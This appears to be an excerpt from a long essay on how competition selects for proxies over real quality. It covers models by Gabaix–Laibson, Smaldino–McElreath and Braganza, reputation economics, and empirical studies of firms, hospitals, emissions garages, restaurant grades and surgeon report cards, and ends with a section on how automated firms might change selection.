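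Suppose a printer costs £100 to make and a lifetime's ink costs £20, but firms charge £80 for the ink. Half of buyers overlook the ink price and end up paying it. The other half buy refills elsewhere, which cost them £30 in money and trouble. A firm makes a £60 profit on ink from half its customers, or an average of £30 per printer, so competition pushes the price of the printer down to £70. Unwary buyers then pay £150 in total and wary ones pay £100. An honest firm that sells both printer and ink at cost has to charge £120 in total.

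The honest firm could advertise its rivals' ink prices. But a buyer who learns about the ink can get the £70 printer and use refills, for a total of £100, so she buys from the rival and the honest firm gains nothing from its advertising. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it arises when the add-on has a close substitute. They find that hidden prices can persist even in highly competitive markets with free advertising, and even when hiding them is wasteful. In the example, each wary buyer spends £30 on refills that the printer firm could have supplied for £20.

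Firms in this market don't make unusual profits, because they use the money from ink to sell printers cheaply. But low profits are not evidence that competition has protected buyers, since the unwary half of buyers subsidises the other half.

### How poor methods spread without intent

Alarm makers and printer firms might choose their strategies deliberately. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a simulation in which standards fall although nobody decides to lower them. A hundred laboratories test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power W, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100, which represents rigour. Greater rigour slows the work but produces fewer false positives:

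chance of starting a study in each period = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

false-positive rate = W / [1 + (1 − W)e].

Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones.

The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Each publishes about 0.08 new findings per period, of which 36% are false. A laboratory with the same power but minimum effort publishes 0.68, nearly nine times as many, and 88% of them are false.

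After each period, the simulation picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten again, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods, with occasional small random changes, and laboratories never alter their own methods. When statistical power stays fixed and effort can evolve, average effort falls over a million periods and false findings become more common. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019), a later paper by Smaldino and others, states that this process requires bottlenecks in hiring or promotion, and that getting through them must depend on measures people can exploit. A retail chain could spread poor hidden quality in the same way if it modelled new branches on its best-selling ones.

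Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat one another's studies. If a replication failed, the original laboratory lost a hundred times what it had gained from the finding. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. They argue that unless other laboratories check every finding several times, some laboratories that cut corners will escape punishment, and those will be the top performers. In a market, a fine might similarly make cheating unprofitable on average but still leave a few lucky cheats as the largest firms, which others then copy.

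*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation rebuilt independently from the original's written description. Its results matched the original's except in runs where the replication rate could evolve, because an error in the original code had stopped a laboratory's replication rate from affecting its success. With the error corrected, sloppy replications take over almost all research for a time because they are easy to publish, and then sloppy new studies displace them. The original conclusion stands, but the model leaves out the wish to do good science, which most real researchers presumably have.

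### Braganza's model of people who care

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates agents, typically 100 of them, who share a goal but compete on a proxy. Braganza had in mind scientists, doctors, teachers, politicians and firms, who all compete on measures that only partly capture what their work is for.

He represents each agent's work as an arrow. Its length is her effort e, and its angle θ shows how she directs that effort. Zero degrees means working purely for the proxy, and the goal lies at an angle γ, which is 45° in the main version. Her results are

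proxy output = e × cos θ

goal output = e × cos(γ − θ).

If γ is 45°, someone who puts ten units of effort purely into the proxy produces 10 units of the proxy and 7.1 of the goal. Someone who puts the same effort purely into the goal produces 10 units of the goal and 7.1 of the proxy. If γ is 90°, working purely for the proxy contributes nothing to the goal, and at larger angles it harms the goal.

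Each agent chooses the effort, e, that gives her the most satisfaction. Her intrinsic motive adds g for each unit of goal output, and effort subtracts e²/t, where t is her talent. The rest of her satisfaction depends on how her proxy output compares with a survival threshold. A share c of the agents fall below it, so if c is 0.9, only the top tenth are safe. A shortfall lowers satisfaction 2.25 times as much as an equal surplus raises it, a figure Braganza takes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on how people weigh losses.

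After the agents have chosen, each agent below the threshold has a chance of being removed, usually 10% per round. A successor to a randomly chosen winner replaces each removed agent. The successor inherits the winner's angle, with a random error of about 2°, but not her talent. In the main version, agents cannot change their own angles.

Without an intrinsic motive (g = 0), the average angle drifts from 22.5° towards zero, as Smaldino and McElreath's results would suggest, and it drifts faster when competition is fiercer. But competition also makes agents work harder, so after a hundred rounds moderate competition (c around 0.6) has served the goal best. Above that level, more agents, especially goal-minded ones, see no hope of reaching the threshold and reduce their effort. Some talented losers still contribute more to the goal than many winners.

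With a moderate intrinsic motive (g = 1), the drift towards pure proxy work stops partway. Agents who get closer to it can score with less effort, but they find their work less satisfying and, on average, don't try hard enough to survive.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit of proxy output brings one unit of satisfaction regardless of what anyone else does, and that g is 1, talent is 10 and γ is 45°. The best level of effort is then 5 × [cos θ + cos(45° − θ)].

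| Angle | Effort | Proxy output | Goal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (pure proxy) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° (pure goal) | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

Selection on proxy output favours agents at 11.25°, where 0° means working purely for the proxy. An agent at 22.5° scores as well as one at 0° because she likes her work more and puts in enough extra effort to compensate. Without this intrinsic motive, agents at 0° would score highest.

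Braganza varied γ from 0° to 180° and g from 0 to 10, along with the level of competition, the risk of removal, the size of copying errors, the spread of talent and the number of agents. Only γ and g had much effect on where the average angle settled. Competition and the risk of removal mainly changed how fast it settled, while the number of agents and the spread of talent mainly changed how much the results varied. If every agent started at the goal and copying was exact, practices never changed, because there was no variation for selection to act on.

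He then let agents choose their own angles. They settled almost at once, about twice as far from pure proxy work as before. The simplified version gives the same doubling, since selection favours 11.25° and an agent who can choose picks 22.5°. In this model, agents who care about the goal protect it better when they decide how they work than when they inherit their methods.

Braganza calls this outcome "lock-in". The agents value the goal and know that they contribute relatively little to it, but the contest stays as it is because any agent who turned further towards the goal would lose rank. The name makes the result sound worse than it is, since the same agents without an intrinsic motive would end up pursuing only the proxy. The simulation gives agents no way to agree on a better proxy or a less intense contest, so it cannot show how hard lock-in would be to escape.

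### How far the contest resembles a market

When c is 0.6, 60 of every 100 agents fall short, however well they all perform. But markets do not have a fixed number of losers, and two bakeries on the same street can both cover their costs. Braganza also ran a version that put less emphasis on the threshold. In it, satisfaction varied linearly with proxy output, and an agent's chance of having successors was proportional to its satisfaction. Moderate competition no longer produced the most effort, but the intrinsic motive still stopped the drift. So the case for moderate competition may not apply to firms, but the effect of the intrinsic motive is more likely to.

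But it is less clear where a firm would get this motive. A scientist who cares about her work may work longer hours for the same salary. A firm gets the same advantage if its staff work harder, or accept lower pay, because they believe in the product. Owners who accept a lower return can also keep a firm pursuing the goal, though they usually have less to reinvest. A firm has neither advantage if its staff and owners care only about money.

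Braganza thinks that bad proxies matter less inside companies than in markets, because competition eventually removes companies that reward staff for the wrong things, but nothing similar removes a market that serves buyers badly. He is too confident that competition removes these companies, since inefficient ones can last a long time. Laws and public pressure also sometimes change the rules of a market.

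Braganza also co-wrote a broader review, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023). It argues that whenever people reward or select on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. The review finds this pattern in neuroscience, economics and ecology, and notes that the failure is often only partial. Researchers from many fields published commentaries. *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024), the reply, takes the commentaries as confirmation that all these cases are instances of the same phenomenon, and welcomes the remedies that several commentators proposed.

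The claim about pressure is plausible, but it leaves open how strong the pressure is and what might outweigh it. Grouping the cases together can also hide differences that affect which remedy works. A fixed wage helps the homeowner whose builder is careless. Advertising ought to help the unwary printer buyer, but no firm can profit from it. Appeals to conscience would have no effect in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, because its laboratories cannot change their methods.

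### When reputation keeps firms honest

In most markets, unlike in these simulations, customers remember which firm let them down, so a firm that expects them to return has a reason to behave well. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981) and Carl Shapiro (1983) analysed when that reason is strong enough to keep firms behaving well.

Suppose a firm makes one sale per period and earns a margin of m on each honest sale. By secretly lowering quality it can save s, but buyers find out by the end of the period and never come back. Cheating therefore brings in an extra s now and costs the firm m in every later period. If r is the interest rate over one period, those lost margins are worth m/r today, so honesty pays if

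m ≥ r × s.

The longer buyers take to find out, the more interest builds up over the period and the larger the margin has to be. If cheating saves £4 per sale, the condition gives these figures:

| Time until buyers find out | Interest over that time | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, at 1% a month | 1% | £0.04 |
| 1 year, at 10% a year | 10% | £0.40 |
| 5 years, at 10% a year | 61% | £2.44 |
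| 10 years, at 10% a year | 159% | £6.37 |

A phone charger and a smoke alarm might each cost £10 to make well and £6 to make badly. If a bad charger fails within a month, a price of £10.04 is enough to deter its maker from cutting quality. If nobody discovers a bad sensor for ten years, the alarm has to sell for about £16.40 to deter its maker. A manager who expects to leave soon cares less about distant losses, which works like a higher interest rate. At 20% a year, the alarm would need a margin of about £21 over its £10 cost.

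If buyers have only a chance q of catching a cheating firm in each period, the condition becomes m ≥ r × s / q. For the charger, a one-in-ten chance of discovery each month raises the minimum margin from 4p to 40p.

Competition can undermine this protection by removing the margin a firm would lose if its customers left. Two firms that each pursue the biggest lead in profit may compete their margins away, and if buyers can't judge quality before they buy, both firms then have a reason to cut it. Klein and Leffler argued that buyers should distrust a price too low to make honesty worthwhile. Firms that charge enough then compete by spending on assets that would lose their value if customers left, such as a brand name or an expensive shopfront. In Shapiro's account, a new firm sells good products at a loss until buyers trust it, then recovers the loss through its later margin.

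The condition describes what a calculating owner would do, but market selection also acts on firms whose owners never make that calculation. In the alarm example, the less reliable maker has 63% of sales after ten years, and rivals may have copied it before the first sensors fail.

### Which goods are at risk

Bread, coffee and haircuts are fairly safe, because buyers judge them within days and buy again soon. Buyers also learn what add-ons such as printer ink cost within months, but this protects them less than its speed suggests. The cheap printer with refills is still the best choice for informed buyers, and unwary new buyers keep arriving, whose spending on ink pays for the cheap printer.

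Firms that pursue a proxy are most likely to win customers when a product's quality takes years to show and buyers seldom buy it twice, as with loft insulation, pensions and professional training. The risk is greater when luck also affects the result. A patient who recovers slowly, for example, cannot easily tell whether the surgeon was careless, which is one reason evidence from hospitals matters. The risk also rises when cheating saves the seller a lot relative to the price, or when the seller can close down and reopen under another name.

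Independent testing can move a product out of this group. If a laboratory could age a smoke alarm by ten years in three months and publish the result, the margin needed to keep the maker honest would fall from £6.37 to about 12p. But the test result is also a proxy, and it helps only if the cheapest way to pass is to fit a sensor that lasts. Without such a test, an alarm that costs £10 to make well has to sell for about £16.40. If buyers would pay no more than £14 for an alarm they could trust, reputation alone will not bring it to market.

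## What does the record of human-run firms show?

A smoke alarm with a worse sensor takes over its market only if customers switch to it faster than they learn that the sensor is worse. Economists have followed thousands of firms to measure how strongly differences between them affect growth and survival, and the effect is usually weaker than in simple models. Others have studied whether competition harms the qualities that buyers can't check, and whether publishing information about those qualities helps. The goal is the owners' profit in the studies of growth and survival, benefit to buyers in those of hospitals, restaurants and nursing homes, and clean air for everyone in those of vehicle emissions.

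### Efficiency, price and survival

Most business statistics record a firm's revenue but not how much it produced, which can hide the difference between a firm that is efficient and one that charges high prices. Suppose two concrete plants use the same labour, machinery and materials. One makes 120 loads and sells them at £80 each, for £9,600. The other makes 100 loads and sells them at £100 each, for £10,000. A researcher who sees only the revenue would call the second plant more productive, although the first makes 20% more concrete.

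*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) avoids this problem by studying industries where quantities and prices can be observed separately. It covers eleven products simple enough to count, including concrete, bread, sugar and petrol, and uses more than 17,000 plant records from US manufacturing censuses between 1977 and 1997. For each plant, it estimates physical productivity, meaning output per unit of input, and demand, meaning how much the plant sold compared with what its price would predict.

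Physically efficient plants tended to charge less, so revenue figures understated their advantage. Efficiency and strong demand both helped a plant survive, and earlier research had underestimated both effects. But a typical difference in demand changed a plant's chance of closing several times as much as a typical difference in physical productivity. New plants were at least as efficient as established ones and charged slightly lower prices, so inefficiency does not explain why they were small.

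Markets therefore selected on profitability in these industries, and efficiency was only one of its sources. The study follows plants over time without an experiment, so it shows which plants closed but can't rule out other causes. Its measure of "demand" is the part of a plant's sales that price doesn't explain. A concrete plant may sell more because it delivers on time, because it is near the building sites, or because its owner is friends with the builders. Strong selection on demand therefore means that plants that attract customers survive, which is a weaker claim than that plants that serve customers well survive.

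### How fast fitter firms grow

In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) studied young businesses across most of the US economy, using a survey that followed 3,140 start-ups from 2004 to 2011. Dropping firms with incomplete records left 863 firms and 3,720 yearly observations of growth. They measured labour productivity as value added (revenue minus bought-in inputs) per employee, and profitability as operating profit divided by revenue. They compared each firm with the average for its broad sector in the same year.

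Dosi and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in sales growth each measure accounts for. When explanations overlap, the share credited to each depends on the order in which they enter the calculation. In a hypothetical case, productivity alone accounts for 20% of the variation, the calendar year alone for 16%, and the two together for 30%. Productivity then adds 20 percentage points if it enters first and 14 if it enters second. They take the average over every possible order, which here gives productivity 17 points and the year 13.

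On this measure, a firm's productivity in the current and previous years accounted for 19–21% of the variation in growth, and profitability for only 1.4%. The low figure for profitability fits poorly with models in which firms grow by reinvesting their profits. Some owners of very profitable firms may not want a bigger business, and some unprofitable firms can borrow to expand.

Even the 19–21% probably overstates selection, because sales affect both sides of the comparison. If a café has a busy year and its sales rise by 20% with the same staff and methods, its value added per employee rises too. Dosi and colleagues accept that such feedback would make selection look stronger than it is. In addition, almost all of productivity's contribution came from *changes* in productivity. A firm's average level over two years accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in growth, whereas under the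 replicator rule a firm outgrows its rivals because its level of fitness is higher.

Selection on productivity could still matter over decades, despite that 0.1%. Suppose the two subscription apps, growing at 10% and 6%, were instead two large groups of firms. If luck moves each firm's annual growth up or down by about 30 percentage points, the difference between the groups accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in growth in any one year. But luck largely cancels out across many firms, so the faster group would still gain share about as quickly as the faster app did.

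The size of the effect is more informative here than the share of variation. When Dosi and colleagues compared different firms, a firm twice as productive as another grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, though the plausible range runs from roughly zero to 4 points. The effect vanished when they compared each firm with its own average, but that method removes the lasting differences between firms on which selection would act. A gap of 2 points is a third of the gap in the smoke-alarm example, so markets may shift towards the favoured firm much more slowly than the example suggests.

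### Which firms close

Dosi and colleagues studied closures using 4,625 yearly observations of 980 firms. They left out firms that merged or found a buyer, since those may have been successes. The table divides the ranked firms into fifths and gives the percentage of each fifth that closed in a year.

| Fifth of firms | Closed, ranked by productivity | Closed, ranked by profitability |
|---|---|---|
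| Lowest | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Second | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Middle | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Fourth | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Highest | 4.3% | 5.7% |

The least productive firms were about twice as likely to close as the most productive. If those rates held for ten years and no firm changed its rank, 38% of the least productive firms would still be trading, compared with 65% of the most productive. The risk of closure fell less steadily as profitability rose, and the most profitable fifth of firms closed slightly more often than the next most profitable fifth. Some owners in the most profitable fifth may have left for a better opportunity.

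After Dosi and colleagues controlled for size, sector, year and location, productivity accounted for about 6% of the variation in closures, and profitability accounted for 0.8%. A firm twice as productive as another had only about a 10% lower risk of closing in a given year. Unlike growth, closure depended on the level of productivity and hardly at all on recent changes in it. The owner's experience, education and age, together with the number of owners, accounted for about 11% of the variation in closures.

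One reason is that owners have different thresholds for acceptable performance, as Javier Gimeno and others argued in research that Dosi and colleagues cite. An accountant with good job offers may close a café that earns £30,000 a year, while someone who loves running cafés may keep open one that earns less.

The strength of selection also varied between industries. Productivity accounted for about 11% of the variation in growth among high-technology firms and 20% among the rest, and for about 17% in concentrated sectors compared with 20% in less concentrated ones. Dosi and colleagues report slightly stronger selection in services than in manufacturing, but they seem to have swapped the labels. The group they call services has 528 observations, the same number they list elsewhere under the industry code for manufacturing.

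Studies of established manufacturers give a similar range. Dosi and colleagues report that productivity explained about 5% of the variation in growth in France and Italy, and 14–20% in work covering China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Selection may look weak partly because researchers define markets too broadly. A firm's overall productivity may be a poor guide to whether buyers prefer one of its cars to a rival's. When Uwe Cantner and others compared compact cars in Germany on price and four main product characteristics, market shares changed as the replicator rule predicts.

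The strength of selection can also change. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that after 2000 the employment growth of US businesses became much less responsive to their productivity, especially among young firms. Productivity differences within industries widened over the same period, so the weaker response can't be explained by firms becoming more alike in productivity.

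### What lets bad practices last

Fontanelli reports that productivity gaps between firms are large and unusually persistent, and that most growth in overall productivity comes from firms learning rather than from better firms displacing worse ones. Good and bad practices therefore both spread slowly through the growth and exit of firms. A firm may survive for decades with a harmful practice that gains it nothing, or while pursuing a worthwhile goal at some cost to itself.

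A field experiment in India shows how even very profitable practices can fail to spread. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants among large textile firms. The consultants introduced routines such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other plants. Many owners had not adopted these routines earlier because they did not know about them or did not believe they would help. Badly managed firms survived competition because well-managed ones could not easily expand, as owners trusted few people outside the family to run another plant.

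Random assignment makes the effect on productivity unusually credible, though the experiment covered only seventeen firms. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), by some of the same researchers, reports on a return visit nine years later. The treated plants had dropped about half of the new practices, often after a manager left. Many of the practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread to other firms.

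### Competition over what buyers notice

Competition can improve quality that customers notice quickly. A shopper who finds no milk, for example, can go to another shop that afternoon. Matsa (2011), in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, measured how often shops ran out of goods, using the price collectors' records behind the US consumer price index. Competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large supermarket chains by about a third.

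Hospitals are a harder case because patients often can't tell whether a different hospital would have treated them better. In 1991 the British government introduced an "internal market" in the National Health Service (NHS). Local public bodies bought care for their residents, and hospitals competed for the contracts, mainly on price. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, measured quality by deaths among heart-attack patients. Heart attacks suit this purpose because ambulances usually take patients to a nearby hospital, so hospitals have little chance to pick healthier ones.

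Propper and colleagues found that competition between hospitals was associated with higher death rates and shorter waiting times. They concluded that hospitals in competitive areas had sacrificed unmeasured quality to shorten waiting times, which buyers could see. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of effort would predict this for a hospital with a fixed number of nurses and beds.

The study relies on changes in government policy. In the working-paper version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) counted the hospitals within thirty minutes' drive of each hospital and followed all of them from 1991 to 1999. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and actively discouraged it afterwards. A permanent difference between cities and the countryside can't explain the result, because it would have been present under every policy, but something else that affected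 city hospitals when the policy changed could. The explanation that effort moved from emergency care to waiting lists is also an inference, because the researchers observed deaths and waiting times, not managers' decisions.

The effect was probably small for any one hospital. *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) used average death rates for 1995–98 and measured competition by where patients could have gone. The expected death rate was higher for a hospital at the 75th percentile of competition than for one at the 25th, by about a fifth of the typical spread between hospitals. This earlier study compares hospitals at a single point in time, so lasting differences between areas are more likely to distort its results.

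### The same health service with fixed prices

In the 2000s another government brought competition back with different rules. According to *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, hospitals now received a fixed, regulated price for each treatment, and every patient could choose between five hospitals. Before the reform, local agencies bargained with hospitals over price and quantity, and doctors sent patients to hospitals that had a contract.

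Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, found that this time competition saved lives without raising costs. They compared how outcomes changed after the reform in areas where patients had several hospitals within reach and in areas where they had few. Like the earlier panel study, this comparison rules out permanent differences between areas as an explanation, but not other changes that happened to favour the competitive areas.

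Fixed prices are a plausible explanation for the opposite results. Suppose a hypothetical hospital treats 1,000 patients at £6,000 each. Each treatment costs £3,000, so the surplus is £3 million. The manager can give up £50 per patient by lowering the price or by improving nursing. The lower price would attract 100 more patients, because the agencies that buy care compare prices carefully. Better nursing would attract only 20 more, because few people find out about it.

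| Choice | Patients | Surplus per patient | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | £3,000 | £3.00m |
| Cut the price by £50 | 1,100 | £2,950 | £3.25m |
| Spend £50 on nursing | 1,020 | £2,950 | £3.01m |

If the manager can set the price, she cuts it, and may even take money out of nursing to cut it further. If the government fixes the price, she can attract patients only through nursing, which just pays for itself. The weak signal of quality then has some influence because no strong price signal outweighs it.

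The level of the fixed price also matters, because a regulator who sets it too low can remove the reason to compete on quality. At £5,000 per treatment, the surplus is £2,000 per patient, or £2 million in total. The extra nursing would bring in twenty more patients but reduce the total surplus to £1.989 million, so the manager would not pay for it.

The two studies can't isolate the effect of fixed prices, because the reform also let patients choose the hospital instead of agencies. A patient about to have surgery has more reason to ask about death rates than an agency trying to stay within its budget. Bevan and Skellern, who reviewed the research on both periods in the *British Medical Journal*, questioned whether it supported government plans to extend competition further. One reason for caution is the use of heart attacks, since these patients rarely choose their hospital. Competition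 must therefore affect them indirectly, perhaps through better management of the whole hospital. Results for hip replacements, where patients do choose, could differ.

### Customers who want the wrong thing

Fixed prices can also make matters worse if customers value something that harms others. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages test cars and the state restricts what they can charge. The tests are meant to get dirty cars repaired, but most drivers just want a certificate.

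Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates. These garages were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed. New garages seemed to use leniency to win business, at least where they could not attract drivers with a lower price.

Drivers knowingly get the lenient tests they want, and the exhaust harms the people who breathe it. Publishing each garage's pass rate would help if drivers wanted accurate tests, but they might instead use it to find a garage likely to pass a dirty car. With prices fixed, both the English hospitals and the New York garages competed on what their customers wanted, which was better care for patients and easier tests for drivers.

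Chance is an unlikely explanation with this much data, but garages choose where to open, and they may cluster in neighbourhoods where cars differ in ways that weren't recorded. The finding that drivers whose cars fail go elsewhere makes the researchers' account more convincing, because it shows how strict garages lose business.

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found something similar among credit-rating agencies, whose fees come from the companies they rate. As Fitch gained market share from the two established agencies, those two issued more favourable ratings that predicted default less accurately. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) can't show that any analyst deliberately inflated a rating, but the companies paying for ratings had an obvious interest in high ones.

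### Earnings targets and research

Shareholders judge managers partly by whether quarterly or annual profits meet stock-market analysts' forecasts. Those profits are a proxy for the company's long-run value. Accounting rules generally treat research spending as an immediate cost, so a manager who expects a profit of £99 million when analysts forecast £100 million can meet the forecast by postponing a £1 million research project.

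Many managers say they would make this kind of trade. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed about 400 financial executives, and 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss of value. The questions were hypothetical, but people seldom have much reason to exaggerate behaviour that makes them look bad.

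In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), Stephen Terry looked for the same behaviour in company accounts by comparing firms that just met analysts' forecasts with firms that just missed them. Research spending grew more slowly at the firms that just met their forecasts, and those firms later produced less innovation. Managers of firms that just missed were paid less, which gives managers a motive to meet forecasts.

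Managers can choose their research budgets to meet a target, whereas in many comparisons around a threshold, luck decides who ends up just above it. The comparison here is evidence that managers do choose budgets this way, but it does not measure how missing a target by accident would affect a company's research.

Terry also built a model of the whole economy, in which pressure to meet targets restrains some managers from spending money on projects that mainly benefit themselves. The proxy can therefore benefit owners on balance, even though the lost research slows economic growth and much of the harm falls on other people. In the model, annual growth falls by a small fraction of a percentage point, but the loss accumulates.

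Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism has done serious harm. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, he points out that critics have been making the charge since around 1980, long enough for the predicted decline in profits to appear, yet profits have been high. This is a good reply to the claim that companies are ruining themselves, but a weaker one to Terry, because the main losers in Terry's model are outside the company.

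### Restaurant grades

If competition goes wrong because buyers can't see quality, publishing a measure of quality ought to help. The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that the grades raised inspection scores, made restaurants' revenue more sensitive to their hygiene, and cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. They argued that diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not account for the whole drop in admissions, so restaurants must have become cleaner.

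To estimate the effect on illness, they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after the change. This works only if illness would otherwise have followed the same course in both places. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that it would not have. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before grading began, so admissions there were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, and found the same apparent effect.

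The reanalysis removes the main evidence that grades prevented illness, though it does not show that they had no effect. The evidence that customers responded to grades remains largely intact, since diners can react to a letter in a window whether or not it predicts food poisoning. Higher inspection scores are harder to interpret, because an inspector who knows that a score of 89 means a B, and that a B may drive customers away, may add a point. In an earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grades did little to help diners choose between them.

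### Surgeons and their report cards

Report cards for heart surgeons changed behaviour more clearly, but partly for the worse. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, had fallen by 41% between 1989 and 1992.

A surgeon can lower her published death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Suppose 80 of her 100 patients are fairly healthy, and 1% of them die after surgery. The other 20 are very ill, and 10% of them die after surgery, but 20% would die without it. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 2.8 deaths, a rate of 2.8%. If she turns away the very ill, her published rate falls to 1%, but expected deaths among the 100 patients rise to 4.8.

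Adjusting for illness is supposed to prevent this, but it can do so only for the conditions in the formula, and a surgeon who examines a patient will notice things the formula omits. If she doesn't trust the formula, she may also refuse a patient whose risk it has measured correctly.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided the problem by counting patients whether or not they had surgery. It used national records of elderly patients with heart disease to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. After the report cards appeared, surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Patients also became better matched with hospitals, but overall, treatment used more resources and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients.

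The comparison between states can't rule out the effect of some other change in New York and Pennsylvania at the time, and Dranove and colleagues limited their conclusion to the short run. Hospitals might improve later, and officials might refine the formula. The study is still stronger evidence of harm than Hannan and colleagues' figures are of benefit, because hospitals could not improve the study's measure of health by turning patients away.

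Report cards may also have worked through surgeons' pride. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, separated two reasons why a surgeon in Pennsylvania might respond to them. A poor result could drive patients away, or it could tell her something new about how she compared with her colleagues. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to the new information as to profit. The exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on a model of what surgeons already believed and what patients wanted. But the result suggests that Braganza's agents, who care about the goal as well as the score, describe surgeons better than agents who care only about winning business.

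### Measured and unmeasured care

Nursing homes allow a direct test of whether publishing some quality measures worsens performance on the others. In 2002 the US government began publishing some quality scores for every home, such as how many residents had pressure sores. Homes continued to report other measures that the government did not publish. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that scores improved on the published measures and worsened on the unpublished ones, as the theory of effort predicts.

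Rachel Werner and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (2009), finding that unpublished aspects of care improved slightly too, on average. These aspects improved most in homes that scored well, or improved a lot, on the published measures, and stayed the same or got worse in homes with low scores. Both studies mainly compare homes before and after the reform. Because every home in the country began reporting at about the same time, neither study has a comparison group to show what would have happened without the reform.

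The results may differ because the researchers chose different unpublished measures. A home that hires more nurses to prevent pressure sores will probably also notice infections sooner, but one that only tells its existing staff to focus on the sores may leave them less time to help residents eat.

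## How would automation change selection among firms?

Even the profitable routines that consultants brought to the Indian textile plants faded over time and seldom spread to other firms. Market selection can accumulate improvements, or abuses, only as fast as firms pass on their practices, and human-run firms do this badly. Automated firms could copy their software exactly. Automation would therefore change inheritance more than any other condition of selection, and better copying would help bad practices persist and spread as much as good ones.

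### Why firms barely evolve

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, accepted that incompetent companies go bust but denied that companies evolve in any strong sense. Much of a company's character comes from a few key people, and a chief executive can't be copied to run a subsidiary. If companies hardly resemble the ones they descended from four generations earlier, the effects of any selection before then have been lost. Yudkowsky compared bankruptcy to the death of stars. Stars that explode young disappear from the night sky, but the surviving stars don't pass on their longevity to new ones.

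DNA is copied far more accurately, with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene that gives a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, and this accuracy allows it to last that long. If companies founded successors every five years, 768 generations would take almost 4,000 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the complicated features of companies come from human intelligence, and that survival or bankruptcy adds only a little information about which features work.

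This is a good argument against expecting markets to design anything intricate, but it is weaker against simple practices, which can spread through growth and imitation without any company having offspring. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a single step can do serious damage, since a self-copying machine that loses its off switch by chance will multiply without evolving further. Making a subscription hard to cancel is about as simple, and rivals can learn how to do it from one profitable example.

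In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern argues that companies vary and undergo selection but cannot replicate themselves. If they could, the descendants of one superbly run company would have taken over every industry within fifty years. But Gwern thinks markets still correct companies from outside. Managers steer by fast internal measures such as daily users, which may be misguided, and profit and bankruptcy act as a slow check on those measures. The check is crude because bankruptcy is a single yes-or-no outcome that follows perhaps billions of decisions. It doesn't show which decision was wrong, and it may come very late, as Gwern notes of Sears, which took decades to fail.

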